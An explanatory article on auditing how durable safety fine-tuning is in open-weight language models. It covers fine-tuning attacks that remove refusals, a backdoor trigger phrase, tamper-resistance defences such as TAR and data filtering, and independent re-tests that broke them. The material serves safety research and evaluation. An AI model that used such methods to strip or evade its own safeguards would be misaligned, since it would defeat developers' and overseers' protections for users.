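# Third-party auditing of the durability of safety fine-tuning in open-weight language models

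## Open weights, safety training and what a durability audit asks

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by calculating how likely each possible next token is. The calculation uses the model's weights, which are numbers that store what it has learned. A modern model has billions of them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API). Others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change them. These models are called open-weight, and examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because developers who publish weights often keep the training code and data private.

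Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a weapon. When a model runs on a company's own server, outsiders can only try to get around the refusals with prompts. With an open-weight model, they can also edit the numbers that produce the refusals. A durability audit tests how much editing it takes to make the model stop refusing.

### How refusal gets into the weights

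The developer first pretrains the model, adjusting its weights on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well. The pretrained model has no particular tendency to follow instructions or refuse them. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of data chosen for a purpose, and safety fine-tuning is fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the two most common techniques. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with the answers it should give, which are refusals when the requests are harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts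 the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

The arithmetic of the simpler technique already shows where the trouble lies. Write θ for the weights, Δθ for a change to them, x for a request and a for the wanted answer. Fine-tuning on a set of such pairs looks for the Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(a | x; θ + Δθ)

which is to say, the change that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the wanted answers are good ones. If they are refusals, the model learns to refuse. If somebody later supplies answers that comply, the same procedure pushes the weights the other way. Safety fine-tuning doesn't install a lock. It leaves the numbers in a certain position, and more training can move them.

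Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so people often use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a method that researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA keeps such a matrix, W, fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while an adapter of rank 4 (B has four columns, A has four rows) adjusts 8,000. The adapter is a small file that its maker can share separately and that anyone can attach to the original model. LoRA makes it easier for a hospital to train a model to write in the style of its own notes. It also makes it easier to carry out, and to test for, malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make a model comply with harmful requests or gain harmful skills.

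Companies that run closed models add filters to trained refusal. These are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer can also release filters with an open-weight model but can't make anyone use them, because whoever runs a downloaded copy decides what other software runs with it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable to release and trivial to disable. Without filters, a downloaded copy has only the safeguards the developer built into the weights: trained refusal, or a lack of hazardous knowledge where the developer kept that material out of the training data.

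### Ten examples, and then harmless ones

In October 2023 Qi and colleagues measured how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusal of harmful requests. They tested one open-weight model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, and one closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through an API. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, written to cover the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The share of Llama-2's answers rated 5 rose from 0.3% to 50% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, and to 80% after a hundred. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become compliant in general rather than memorising the bad answers. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples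 to train the models to refuse, and Qi and colleagues concluded that such safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

Safety also weakened when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on popular datasets of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, the sort a business might use to make a model more helpful. Llama-2's rate of worst-rated answers rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%, depending on the dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from around 5% to 24% on one dataset and 32% on another. The deliberate attack caused a much larger loss, but this one happened without anyone trying to cause it. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite the old, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness, and don't choose between the two explanations. The models complied more often with some kinds of harmful request, including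 those about malware and fraud, than with others. Qi and colleagues worried that someone might tune a model into, say, a tutor for high-school pupils and trust the original developer's safety work without checking whether it still holds.

Both models are old now, and the percentages don't describe current ones, but the pattern has held up. Casper and colleagues cite several later studies in which benign fine-tuning, adversarial fine-tuning or other changes to the weights brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released. They also report that, outside research, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards.

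Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that a small number of statistical outliers cause most of the damage to safety from fine-tuning on harmless data. On the same 330 requests and the same five-point scale, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.18 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a hundred randomly chosen harmless examples, its score was almost unchanged, at 1.13 or 1.21 depending on the dataset. After a hundred outliers it averaged 3.47 or 3.71, compared with 3.55 after a hundred openly harmful examples. Data with nothing objectionable in it can therefore do as much harm as data that any toxicity screen would catch. The effect appeared across seven models, and most of the existing countermeasures that Guan and colleagues tried did not stop it.

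The large safety losses from harmless data came from people who selected outliers for that purpose, so one should be careful about calling them accidental. A hundred randomly chosen examples had no effect, and fine-tuning on the full harmless datasets raised the average only to 1.38 and 1.61. Accidental loss is real but modest in these results.

### Stating the question so that it has an answer

An auditor can't say whether a safeguard is durable without specifying how much effort the attacker will make to remove it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make removal onerous. If they are right, every safeguard will fail an audit that puts no limit on the attacker's time, and most will pass if the limit is a minute.

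To get an answer, an auditor has to fix several things in advance. The first is which safeguard is on trial, since trained refusal and missing knowledge can fail separately. Then comes the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. The spending part needs a figure, the attack budget, in training steps, data, computing, money or number of attempts. Last, the auditor needs a measure of harm and a pass mark. Let A be the set of all tampering that the threat model and the budget permit, m(a) the harm measured after a particular act of tampering a, and τ the pass mark. The safeguard holds if

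max m(a) ≤ τ, taken over every a in A

and otherwise it fails. No auditor can try everything in A. An audit tries some of it and reports the worst result, which may fall well short of the true maximum. One success within the budget is therefore enough to show that the safeguard failed, while a run of unsuccessful attacks shows only as much as the auditor's effort and skill allow.

The 2023 experiment fits this form well because Qi and colleagues wrote down their threat model. The safeguard was the trained refusal of Llama-2-7b-Chat. The attacker wanted a model that no longer obeyed its safety rules, could choose the training data, and used the vendor's standard fine-tuning procedure. If the budget is ten training examples and the measure is the share of answers given the worst rating, the result is 50%. The safeguard would fail with a pass mark of 10% but pass with an absurdly lenient one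 of 60%, and a reader who saw only "passed" would not know which had been used. The threat model was also narrow for open weights. Qi and colleagues restricted the attacker to the standard procedure so that the results would also cover closed models, but someone with a copy of the weights can use other procedures.

The measure can mislead even when the pass mark is sensible, because a model may behave quite differently on requests that aren't in the test. Qi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave worst-rated answers to only 4.2% of the plain requests, close to the untouched model's rate. When the requests contained a hidden trigger phrase, the figure was 63.3%.

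### Who runs the test

A developer can test its own safeguard, or pay or invite others to test it. People with no tie to the developer can also test it unasked. Who does the testing matters because the developer wants to release the model, and testers who depend on the developer for fees or access have a reason to be lenient.

Papers on auditing use "second party" and "third party" inconsistently, so a testing firm that a developer hires to examine its model could be either. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses "second party" for a contractual counterparty, such as a customer checking that a supplier kept its terms, or for someone the counterparty hires. Its examples of third-party audits include a review that Facebook engaged a non-profit to carry out, so the hired firm could count as a third party. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and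 colleagues, 2024) classes the same firm as a second party, because it defines a third party as having no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the firm an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a second party can be another team inside the same company. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the confusion and recommend looking at the arrangements instead of the label.

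The meaning of "audit" is also unsettled. Hartmann and colleagues count academics who probe a system uninvited as auditors, but the convention that Raji and colleagues describe does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as third-party checking based on deep access to non-public information, and it concentrates on closed models, mostly leaving out open-weight ones. In much of the published work on durability, researchers download a model and attack it, which would not count as auditing under either that definition or the convention Raji and colleagues describe.

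A third-party audit of durability is a test by people independent of both the model's developer and the safeguard's inventor. The inventor is often a university group with no stake in the model but a considerable stake in the safeguard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets demanding conditions for independence. Evaluators must use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their computing, and be able to run and repeat the tests over time. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners it had vetted, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Those partners may have done excellent work, but the arrangement fell well short of independence because Z.ai chose them.

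### Release goes one way

Fine-tuning can also remove a closed model's safeguards, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stanford HAI (2024), in a policy brief on the Qi experiments, warned that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But the company behind an API controls the process, so it can inspect the training data and add its own. When Qi and colleagues mixed a hundred safety examples into the hundred harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-rated answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. This rate is still far above the original 1.8%, but a company can impose the countermeasure on every API customer, while nobody can impose it on a person training a downloaded copy.

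The larger difference is in what a developer can do after something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

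The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, explains that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Hosting sites can remove the model, which deters many casual misusers, but a determined one can find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, so companies that have built products on the old weights may keep using them with their flaws. The developer also has few ways to see what people do with the model.

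None of this shows that a given release is a mistake. Open weights let researchers and small organisations study and adapt models they couldn't afford to train, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues describe one way to assess a release, which is to consider its marginal risk, or how much it adds to the danger that existing models and other tools already pose. They also point out that small additions can accumulate over successive releases. The stakes rise as open models improve, and by October 2026 they were only a few months behind closed ones, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report covering the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. Developers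 who overestimate a safeguard can repair it later if the model is closed, but they can't fix copies of open weights that others have already downloaded, so they need an accurate estimate before release.

Researchers disagree about what the tests so far show. Some think developers can build safeguards that withstand a realistic attacker. Others reply that such claims have not held up in independent testing. Still others would measure what a model can do without its safeguards, on the assumption that someone will remove them.

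## The case that safeguards can be built to last

People who hold this view think a developer can make a safeguard so slow or data-intensive to remove, or its removal so damaging to the model's general ability, that most attackers will fail or give up. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) limit the attacks a safeguard has to withstand by assuming that the attacker won't use a significant fraction of the computing that went into pretraining, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards from scratch.

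People on this side can grant Casper and colleagues their point about unlimited fine-tuning. The dispute is over how much is enough, and whether the developer can raise the figure. The size of the model may raise it too. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. (Some of them work at Z.ai, which releases such models.)

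### Fifteen defences, two strategies

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys and classifies fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later. It argues from re-tests of six that longer training wears most of them down. The classification is useful whether or not one accepts that argument.

An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. A defence can try to prevent either. Twelve of the fifteen defences use a strategy that Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, which tries to keep the attacker's training steps from making much progress. The other three use self-destruction. They let harmful training make the model compliant, but try to make that training ruin the model's utility (its general ability) as well.

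The methods look very different in their original papers, but most of the difference goes away once one writes down what each developer minimises. As before, θ stands for the weights. A loss is the model's average prediction error on some set of examples, so a low loss means that the model readily produces the answers in that set. Three losses matter here:

- L_h, the loss on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The attacker wants this low.
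- L_s, the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals.
- L_c, the loss on ordinary tasks. Everybody wants this low.

A developer who didn't care about tampering would minimise L_align = L_s + L_c, which gives a model that refuses harmful requests and is useful otherwise. Each defence adds to this objective, and Zloczower and colleagues find that the additions follow four templates.

The *robust-alignment basin* is a region of weights in which the model stays aligned even if somebody nudges it:

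L(θ) = max L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ), the maximum taken over every δ in Δ

Here δ is a small change to the model's weights or internal activity, Δ is the limited set of changes the developer chose to guard against, and λ sets how much utility counts. The developer looks for the worst change in the set and trains the model to refuse despite it. VAA, for example, makes such changes to the weights during safety training and emphasizes the group of examples the model currently handles worst.

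*Harmful-information removal* goes after the material that an attacker would build on:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R(θ; D_h)

D_h is a set of harmful examples. Because of the minus sign, minimising the expression raises the loss on these examples. The penalty R is large while the model's internal activity on D_h still has usable structure, and β and α set the strength of the two terms. RepNoise, the simplest method of this kind, trains the model until its activity on harmful text looks like random noise, so that later training has less structure to use.

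In a *look-ahead* defence, the developer simulates the attack:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

SimAttack is a short run of harmful training on D_h, θ′ is the set of weights it produces, and R is a penalty on whatever the developer doesn't want in θ′. In Booster, the simulation is a single step and R measures how much that step reduced the harmful loss. CTRAP uses the same template for self-destruction, with R chosen so that the attacked model outputs a fixed error token in ordinary conversation.

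The *coupling trap* contains no simulated attack. It ties harmful progress directly to a loss of utility:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of ordinary tasks, and L_couple is low when getting better at D_h means getting worse at D_c. SEAM creates this coupling through gradients. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a training step of size η moves the weights the opposite way. To a first approximation, a step that reduces the harmful loss L_h changes the ordinary-task loss L_c by −η ∇L_h · ∇L_c. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and L_c rises, so each step towards compliance makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

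| Template | What the developer builds in | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-alignment basin | Alignment that survives small nudges | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Harmful-information removal | Internal activity with little for an attacker to use | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Look-ahead | A good outcome after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) |
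| Coupling trap | Loss of utility tied to harmful progress | SEAM, SDD |

These categories overlap. For example, Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under the basin template but also discuss it as a look-ahead defence, because its developers train the model against generated attacks.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed the look-ahead defence TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in 2024. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mostly to limit what the model knows rather than to make it refuse. They wanted the model to do badly on questions about biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity, even after an attacker had tried to teach it the subject.

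The method has two phases. In the first, the developer applies an ordinary safeguard, which needn't resist tampering at all. The second phase is a loop:

1. Take the current weights and run a simulated attack on them, 64 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text.
2. Measure how well the safeguard survived in the attacked weights, and work out which change would have made it survive better.
3. Apply that change to the weights as they were before the attack, along with a correction that protects utility.
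4. Repeat, 750 times in the knowledge experiments, with attacks drawn from a varied set.

The third step uses a shortcut. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the end of a 64-step attack requires tracing the effect back through all 64 steps, which takes a lot of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead assume that changing the starting weights would change the attacked weights by the same amount. They compute the change that would improve the attacked weights and apply it to the starting weights.

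Written out, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over attacks drawn from the training set of attacks. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the safeguard has survived, and the two λ's set the balance between durability and utility. L_retain has two parts, both measured on harmless text. The first is the ordinary prediction loss. The second, ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖², keeps the model from drifting by penalizing the squared distance between its current internal activity on a text x and its activity before the second phase began.

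The strength of the defence depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. An earlier method took the obvious approach of making the attacker's own loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that such training can become unstable, and that the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack but then fell back to a low level. So for hazardous knowledge they maximised entropy instead, which means training the attacked model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens. With that loss, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

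They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on the finished models, most 500 steps long, using several kinds of optimiser, data and training method. The questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous. Guessing scores 25%. RMU, included for comparison, is an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining.

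| Subject | Undefended | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Utility, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

By these figures, RMU had almost no effect once the model was attacked, while TAR kept the model's performance near random guessing. But TAR also reduced utility, measured on the unrelated subjects of the MMLU benchmark, by an average of 10.6 percentage points (last column), a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model.

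TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary refusal-trained model. The TAR model's score for conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The improvement in refusal is too small to justify releasing a dangerous model.

Tamirisa and colleagues also report that the defence held up unevenly against parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and against some training settings unlike those in the simulated attacks used to build it. They expected later work to fix this easily, since they could patch particular weaknesses once they knew of them. They added some of the 26 test attacks during development, after finding that those attacks broke earlier versions. This is good practice for building a defence, but it makes the averages less trustworthy,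 because they include attacks the designers had already worked on.

### Longer rehearsals

If a defence weakens when the real attack differs from the rehearsal, one remedy is a longer rehearsal. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER that makes this affordable. In TAR, the developer runs a new simulated attack for every single update of the defence. In PATCHER, the developer runs one attack of 300 steps, records the total displacement δ that it caused in the weights, and uses the same δ for the next 1,000 updates. Each update reduces

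α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked version of the model counts.

The paper also contains a mathematical argument for long rehearsals. Suppose the real attack will last T steps and the rehearsal lasts R, with R no greater than T. For small training steps of size η, the relative error in the defender's estimate of which way to move the weights is at most about

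η [M₋ T + M₊ G (T − R)]

M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the attacker's and the defender's losses curve, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. Lengthening the rehearsal shrinks the second term, which is the argument for PATCHER. But the first term remains and grows with T, which the attacker chooses, so even a defender who rehearses the full attack has a weaker guarantee against a longer attack.

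The main experiments used a small model with 1.5 billion weights and attacks of 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and ordinary maths problems. When the harmful examples came from the same collection as those in the rehearsals, the attacked model gave fully harmful answers to 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5% of the requests in three benchmarks, compared with 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% for a model given ordinary safety fine-tuning. TAR did worse than ordinary safety fine-tuning in this comparison. The model could still learn maths from the harmless examples. Training with rehearsals took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety fine-tuning, or about one and a half times as long on more hardware.

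Protection was weaker against unfamiliar data. With one other harmful dataset, the figure on the first benchmark was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% without the defence. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. PATCHER makes real progress on cost and makes some attacks much less effective, but its best results are against attackers whom the developer has more or less anticipated.

### Leaving the knowledge out

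The defences described so far all start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material the developer wants to keep from attackers. Pretraining data filtering instead leaves that material out of the pretraining text. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it to the model rather than just uncover it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in the filtering. The target was again knowledge close to biological weapons, as measured by the biology part of WMDP.

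Their filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, such as the names of pathogens. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and stay in. A small language model trained on expert-labelled examples then classifies the rest, and those it classifies as too close to the target are removed. Because most documents never reach the model, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training.

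The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training run and 9.36% in a final phase on higher-quality text. A looser version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% there. Both versions err heavily towards removing too much, and they removed many harmless biology documents.

O'Brien and colleagues used a far larger attack budget than TAR's, fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the target subject, and the models still resisted. The best safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. The filtered models also withstood harmless fine-tuning, which undermines many safeguards. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not change their scores on the hazardous subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking,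 a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no loss on 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading. They warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. The models were also weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the WMDP biology questions right, and none of them was trained as a chatbot. The experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would work for a much larger model that is better at working things out from the remaining text.

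O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra cost very little. The researchers hope instead that attackers will struggle to get good training data. The WMDP questions and the text collections that go with them cost more than $200,000 to make, and that material is fairly harmless. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find real experts to assemble good training text on an actually dangerous subject. That seems plausible to me, but the argument depends most on how the quality of such a collection relates to how well an attack works, and they say nobody has worked that out.

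### What filtering doesn't cover

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if that information appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions that non-experts would find hard on their own but trivial with a particular scientific abstract to read. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. An attacker who can find the right documents, or connect the model to a search tool, can therefore get around much of the safeguard without changing the weights.

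There are two replies to this. One is that a person who can find the document could read it without the model, so the model may add little. The other is that defences can be combined. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it bad at using biological text even when the text was in the prompt. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

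Filtering also seems to suit some kinds of harm better than others. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because filtering works better on knowledge than on propensity. A filter can remove the source of precise facts about virology, which come from a small share of the training text, but a model needs no special facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence similarly and add that filtering out very narrow scientific topics hasn't given lasting protection either. They leave open how well filtering would work for hacking, where attack and defence take nearly the same skills.

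This is a considerable restriction because most of what safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse is propensity in this sense, which filtering does not durably protect against.

### The gpt-oss result

The main report on the other side, OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes how the company filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for gpt-oss, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. The researchers then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that is about as good on general benchmarks and had no such cut. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology, but it was no worse once they had trained both models not to refuse.

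This counts against the idea that any filtering is enough. It is weaker evidence against *Deep Ignorance*, first because removing half of a large biology collection still leaves a lot of biology, while O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything their blocklist could find. Second, the comparison with o4-mini measured what the models knew, not how much fine-tuning it would take to teach them more. Wallace and colleagues conclude that attackers may not gain much quickly by giving gpt-oss the missing biology text, which is mildly reassuring. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filter probably matter a great deal, but note that precise comparisons are hard because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

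### Finer filters and active suppression

Two papers from 2026 strengthen the case for building in safeguards during pretraining. Both use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and try to limit a model's medical knowledge while preserving its knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. A classifier marks the medical words within a text, and the model either gets no training signal from them or gets a blank in their place. A page about a politician that mentions an illness can then stay in the training data, with only the medical words filtered. In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, this reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did and reduced knowledge of biology less.

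Over the range tested, the effect also grew with the size of the model, despite the worry that bigger models would get past a filter more easily because they need less text to learn from. Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest model, token filtering brought this down to about one seven-thousandth of the computing they had used, and document filtering to about one thirtieth. Token filtering also resisted adversarial fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method.

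Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This eases another worry, that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it, which would force developers to choose between data filtering and refusal training.

Filtering only withholds text, but a developer can also try to push the model away from the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something like this by adding false documents about biological threats to the training text, and got no clear benefit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success in *DETER*. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on filtered text, they took one step in the reverse direction on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker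 had to train each model on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

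The ratio in the last column rises steeply, and other abilities declined modestly. The largest model was slightly worse on general questions and somewhat worse on biology than with filtering alone.

Two million tokens, though, is only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data. Filtering alone failed after a hundred thousand tokens, which seems hard to reconcile with the 300 million that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The gap is probably partly due to different measures. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, long before it can answer questions about their content. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models and also scored medical questions, the suppressed models remained worse than those with document filtering alone until the end, but by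 then they were no worse at medicine than models with token filtering.

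## The case that independent tests do not bear the claims out

Nearly all the evidence that built-in safeguards can last comes from their developers, who also chose the attacks and decided when to stop testing. Developers have to test their own work, so there is nothing improper in this, but a good result can come from either a strong defence or a weak attack. Sceptics think weak attacks explain most of the published results.

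Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a team from Princeton and Google, re-tested two of the defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They chose these two because each came with a stated threat model and a definition of failure, so its claims could be checked. RepNoise's inventors had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined described 28 attacks and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

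The re-test was fair. The team downloaded the protected models the inventors had published, used only fine-tuning attacks because the inventors' claims covered only those, and checked their set-up with both groups of inventors.

### The same attack, five times

Fine-tuning involves chance because a training program normally shuffles its examples. A random seed, the starting number for the program's random choices, determines the order. RepNoise's developers switched shuffling off in their tests. TAR's developers left it on, but Qi and colleagues found that another part of the program could cancel it. An attack without shuffling gives much the same result on every run, which looks reassuring.

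Qi and colleagues restored the shuffling, otherwise kept the inventors' code and settings, and ran each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, so the inventors had reported what they saw, but the defenses did far worse in the worst runs. TAR's inventors had reported that two of the three repeated attacks failed completely and that the third brought the model to about 45% on the biosecurity questions. In the re-test, all three attacks brought the model above 60% at least once, not far short of the undefended model's score of about 70%. With RepNoise, the worst run in two of the three training settings left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

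A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If, for illustration, each run of an attack has a 30% chance of breaking a defence, a developer who runs it once will see the defence hold 70% of the time. An attacker needs only one successful run and can use seeds the developer doesn't control. Five runs will succeed at least once 83% of the time.

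### Other small changes

Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' custom training programs with a standard one. The attacks generally became more reliable and more successful against both defences. One of the custom programs had used part of the attacker's training on padding, the blank tokens added to make short texts the same length. In the RepNoise tests, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data that the inventors had used to build the defence and to attack it, so the tests measured little about how the defence handled unfamiliar questions.

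The team also changed the training schedule, which controls how large the steps are at different points in the run. One change turned an attack that sometimes failed into one that worked consistently. The new attacks needed about as much computing as the old ones, so extra computing doesn't explain the difference.

I think the most damaging result came when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both protected models on data that contained none of the material the defences were supposed to remove, in one case only a hundred harmless examples. The models regained much of the lost ability, which they could not have done if the information had been gone. RepNoise's developers had written that their method works by removing information about harmful material, and TAR's had presented theirs as a durable form of unlearning. Both methods seem to have mostly made the information hard to reach.

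The hazardous knowledge was sometimes not very hard to reach. One protected model scored close to 25%, the level of guessing, when testers asked the benchmark's questions in their usual format. When they asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and had people or another model read the full answers, the score rose above 45% without any change to the weights. A later release of that model did not have this weakness.

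### What the average hid

TAR's main result is an average over many attacks, and Qi and colleagues object that these attacks were similar. In the biosecurity tests, 20 of the 28 attacks fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two were of a type that both teams had found to work, so they barely affected the average.

The published version of the paper, by Tamirisa and colleagues, describes 26 attacks and prints the result of each, so a reader can compare the average with the worst case:

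| Subject | Undefended | TAR, average after attacks | TAR, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 38% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 36% |

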